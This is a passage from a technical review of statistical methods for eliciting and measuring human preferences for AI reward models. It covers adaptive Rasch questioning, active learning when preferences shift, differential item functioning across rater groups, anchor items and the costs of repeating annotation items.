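On the controversial cases, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1, so haste doesn't seem to explain these reversals. People's answers were also less stable when their fitted Bradley–Terry scores for the two patients were close, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the score gap. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the repeated answers helped determine the scores.

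The researchers also trained a separate model on each day's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89%. Real people may have fallen short of 89% because their priorities changed from day to day, or because they had fixed priorities but sometimes chose at random, which the simulated person never did. Comparing changes within a day with changes between days would help distinguish the two explanations.

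### Why adaptive questions find unsettled preferences

For a Rasch item, the information in an answer is p(1 − p), and the chance that a second answer will differ is 2p(1 − p), so the most informative item is also the one on which a person is most likely to change their answer. An adaptive test of views on kidney allocation would soon drop cases like the three that nearly everyone agreed on and select cases where people change their minds.

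Relying on close choices is not a problem if the model is right. But small influences such as the wording or a passing mood, like the order effects described earlier, matter most in close choices, and the test treats their effects as evidence about the trait.

Adaptive testing also hides non-attitudes, because it selects questions close to the current estimate of a user's trait. Suppose a user has no view on caution and answers at random. The model predicts that about half the answers to these questions will be positive, and random answers roughly match that prediction. After 41 well-matched Rasch items, the program will report a trait near the middle of the scale with a standard error of 0.30, just as it would for someone with a settled, moderate view.

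A few lopsided questions would distinguish people with settled views from people answering at random. If the trait and the item's location are 3 units apart, someone with a settled view gives the expected answer 95% of the time. Over five such questions, that person would give every expected answer 78% of the time, compared with 3% for someone answering at random. These questions add little information about the trait, so an adaptive program won't choose them unless the developer reserves places for them.

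### When active questioning loses its advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with unstable or complicated preferences. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 comparisons, and a linear model predicted their answers to 1,000 others. The researchers compared two active methods of choosing questions with random selection. One picked the comparison closest to the model's current boundary between the two answers. The other used information gain (BALD) and generally did better. The table compares it with random selection.

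| What went wrong | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences changed, 5 features | Often better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often similar or worse |
| Person used if-then rules | Slightly better with many features; similar or worse with few |
| Person combined features or used hidden ones | Advantage shrank as the mismatch grew |
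| Noise in each answer | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Noise in the person's priorities | About the same at almost every noise level |

A late change in a person's preferences makes active questioning less effective because the program has chosen its questions to refine a description of those preferences that is now wrong. The old answers also still influence which questions it picks next. Randomly chosen questions don't depend on the old answers, although the fitted model still does.

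The last two rows need a closer look. With noise in the answers, the program observes the sign of w·x + ε, where w is the person's weights, x is the difference in features, and ε has variance σ². With noise in the priorities, the person draws new weights for every question. Each weight has variance σ²/d, where d is the number of features, so the noise in the score gap has variance

σ²|x|² / d

In both cases, doubling the differences between two options doubles the score gap. In the second case, it also doubles the typical size of the noise, so a program can't get a clearer answer by choosing options that are further apart.

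The simulations also make noisy priorities look worse than noisy answers because the same σ means different amounts of noise. The features ranged from 1 to 10. If they were evenly spread, the squared difference between two options on a feature would average 16.5, and the same σ would add about four times as much noise to a typical score gap when applied to priorities as when applied to answers. Setting σ to 0.5 for priorities would therefore disturb a typical comparison about as much as setting it to 2 for answers. At that level of answer noise, choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random.

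Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones, since people often form preferences while answering unfamiliar questions. Stanford recommends similar remedies for systems that learn while serving users, because the usual performance guarantees assume that preferences don't change. But discounting old answers limits precision. If each answer's weight falls by 10% with every new question, even an endless test is only as precise as 19 equally weighted answers. For Rasch items, the standard error can't fall below 0.46. A developer should therefore check that preferences are changing before discarding old answers.

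### When the same question measures different things

A person's answers can be consistent without being comparable to other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators rating how "helpful" responses are, where one takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each annotator could rate a repeated item the same way every time, so repeating items would not reveal that they interpret the word differently. Personalisation may be appropriate if annotators disagree because they value different things, but the developer should rewrite the question if they interpret it differently.

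*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) quotes William Meredith's formal definition of measurement invariance from 1993. Among people with the same trait, the distribution of answers must be the same in every group. An item that breaks this rule has differential item functioning (DIF):

P(y = 1 | θ, group 1) ≠ P(y = 1 | θ, group 2)

Suppose θ is how much a person values caution, and an item compares a reply that says to see a doctor with one that suggests a home remedy. In group 1, seeing a doctor is free, and the probability of choosing the first reply is σ(θ). In group 2, a visit is expensive, and the probability is σ(θ − 1). A person with θ = 0.5 would choose the first reply 62% of the time in group 1 and 38% of the time in group 2.

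If the program assumes a location of 0.5 for everyone and asks only questions like this, it will estimate θ at about 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. More answers will make both estimates look more precise without bringing them closer to 0.5. The item still has the same discrimination in both groups, a weaker condition called metric invariance. The program can therefore rank people within each group, but it can't compare the groups' averages.

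Two groups can answer an item differently without the item having differential item functioning (DIF). *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Black raters might apply a stricter standard to every conversation, in which case the item works the same way for both groups. If Black and White raters with the same general standard still differ on this conversation, it has DIF. The reason would be easy to understand, and a developer shouldn't treat the stricter answers as errors.

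### Anchor items

To detect DIF, a developer needs people from different groups who have the same trait. Anchor items, which the developer has good reason to think work the same way for everyone, provide the match. The developer estimates θ from the anchors and then fits the answers to the suspect item:

log-odds of a positive answer = aθ − b + cg

where g is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. If c is zero, the item has the same location in both groups. In the doctor example, c is −1. Adding a term in g × θ would show whether the item's discrimination also differs. With 100 people per group at θ = 0.5, the expected difference between 62% and 38% is about 3.6 standard errors, so the developer would probably detect it.

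The answers alone can't show that the anchors work the same way in both groups. If every item is 1 unit harder to endorse in group 2, the data look exactly as they would if group 2 valued caution 1 unit less. Testers can drop anchors that behave differently from the rest and repeat the analysis, but to find a bias that all the items share, they need outside evidence, such as interviews about how people understood the questions.

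*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses anchoring to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. It fixes the comments' scores and the survey questions' difficulties at their values from human data, then estimates the remaining parameters from the models' ratings. It also builds a scale from the models' ratings alone. If the questions' order of difficulty on that scale differs from their order on the human scale, the questions probably don't mean the same thing to the models as to people.

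Personalised questions make this harder because each question gets fewer answers. Suppose a program picks 20 questions for each user from a bank of 500, using all the questions equally often. With 1,000 users in each group, each question gets 40 answers per group. For the doctor item, the standard error of c would then be about 0.46, even if the program knew every user's trait, compared with 0.09 if everyone answered the item. The developer also has to test all 500 questions, and with only 40 answers per group, many harmless ones will look suspicious by chance.

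Adaptive selection also leaves the groups with fewer questions in common. The doctor item makes people in group 2 look less cautious, so the program gives them different questions next. If it estimates their traits from other questions with the same bias, matching people on those estimates will hide the DIF. And if users judge responses to their own prompts, they may have no items in common, so researchers can compare only broad features of the prompts.

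### Tests on data for AI

Most of the available tests concern hate speech or safety ratings. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group. Because of this pattern, the comments a filter removes depend on who labelled its training data.

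*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used factor analysis to compare hate-speech annotators by age and personality, and found that the groups failed a test of strict invariance, a demanding standard that requires even the amount of noise in each item to be the same across groups. Failing it shows that the groups respond differently, but doesn't by itself show that their average ratings can't be compared.

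PluriHarms comes closer to ordinary chatbot data. Li, Mire and colleagues tested whether features of a prompt affect some annotators more than others, controlling for how high or low each kind of annotator tends to rate. They found many such interactions. For example, the effect of child harm on ratings varied with annotators' race, sexual orientation and political affiliation. The interactions were small, with coefficients of about 0.03, and the researchers didn't match annotators using anchor items.

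None of these studies tests comparisons between chatbot responses, the usual data for reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis but didn't run one. Unlike severity, the DIF in the doctor example would not cancel out in a comparison.

### The price of repeats and a common core

Repeating items adds fairly little to the cost of a large annotation project. Ghafouri and colleagues describe five annotators who each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments, or $250 on a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between a judgment and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Adding reworded versions of some items raises the extra cost to 15–25%. A full study, with retests after a week or two, DIF analysis and interviews, adds 50% or more.

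Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one annotator's rate of agreement. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points. Users who answer only ten questions can't be given that many repeats.

Asking everyone a common core of questions makes people comparable but leaves fewer questions for the program to personalise. Suppose a 20-question Rasch test includes five core questions, each 1.5 units from the user's trait, and the other 15 are perfectly matched to the user. Each core question provides about 0.15 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched question. The total falls from 5 units to 4.5, so two more perfectly matched questions would make up the difference.

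Having every rater answer every question takes far more judgments. PluriHarms collected 15,000 ratings for its 150 prompts. In DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that *GRASP* (2023) analyses, 104 raters judged every conversation on 16 aspects of safety, for a total of 582,400 judgments. These datasets are good for studying disagreement, but a developer training a reward model would usually get more from judgments on a wider range of prompts.

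The repeated questions can also come from the core set. If each of 1,000 users answers five core questions and then answers one of them again a week later, the single repeat gives very little information about any one user. But if 80% of all the repeated answers matched the originals, that overall agreement rate would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the developer could compare the rate between groups and between questions.
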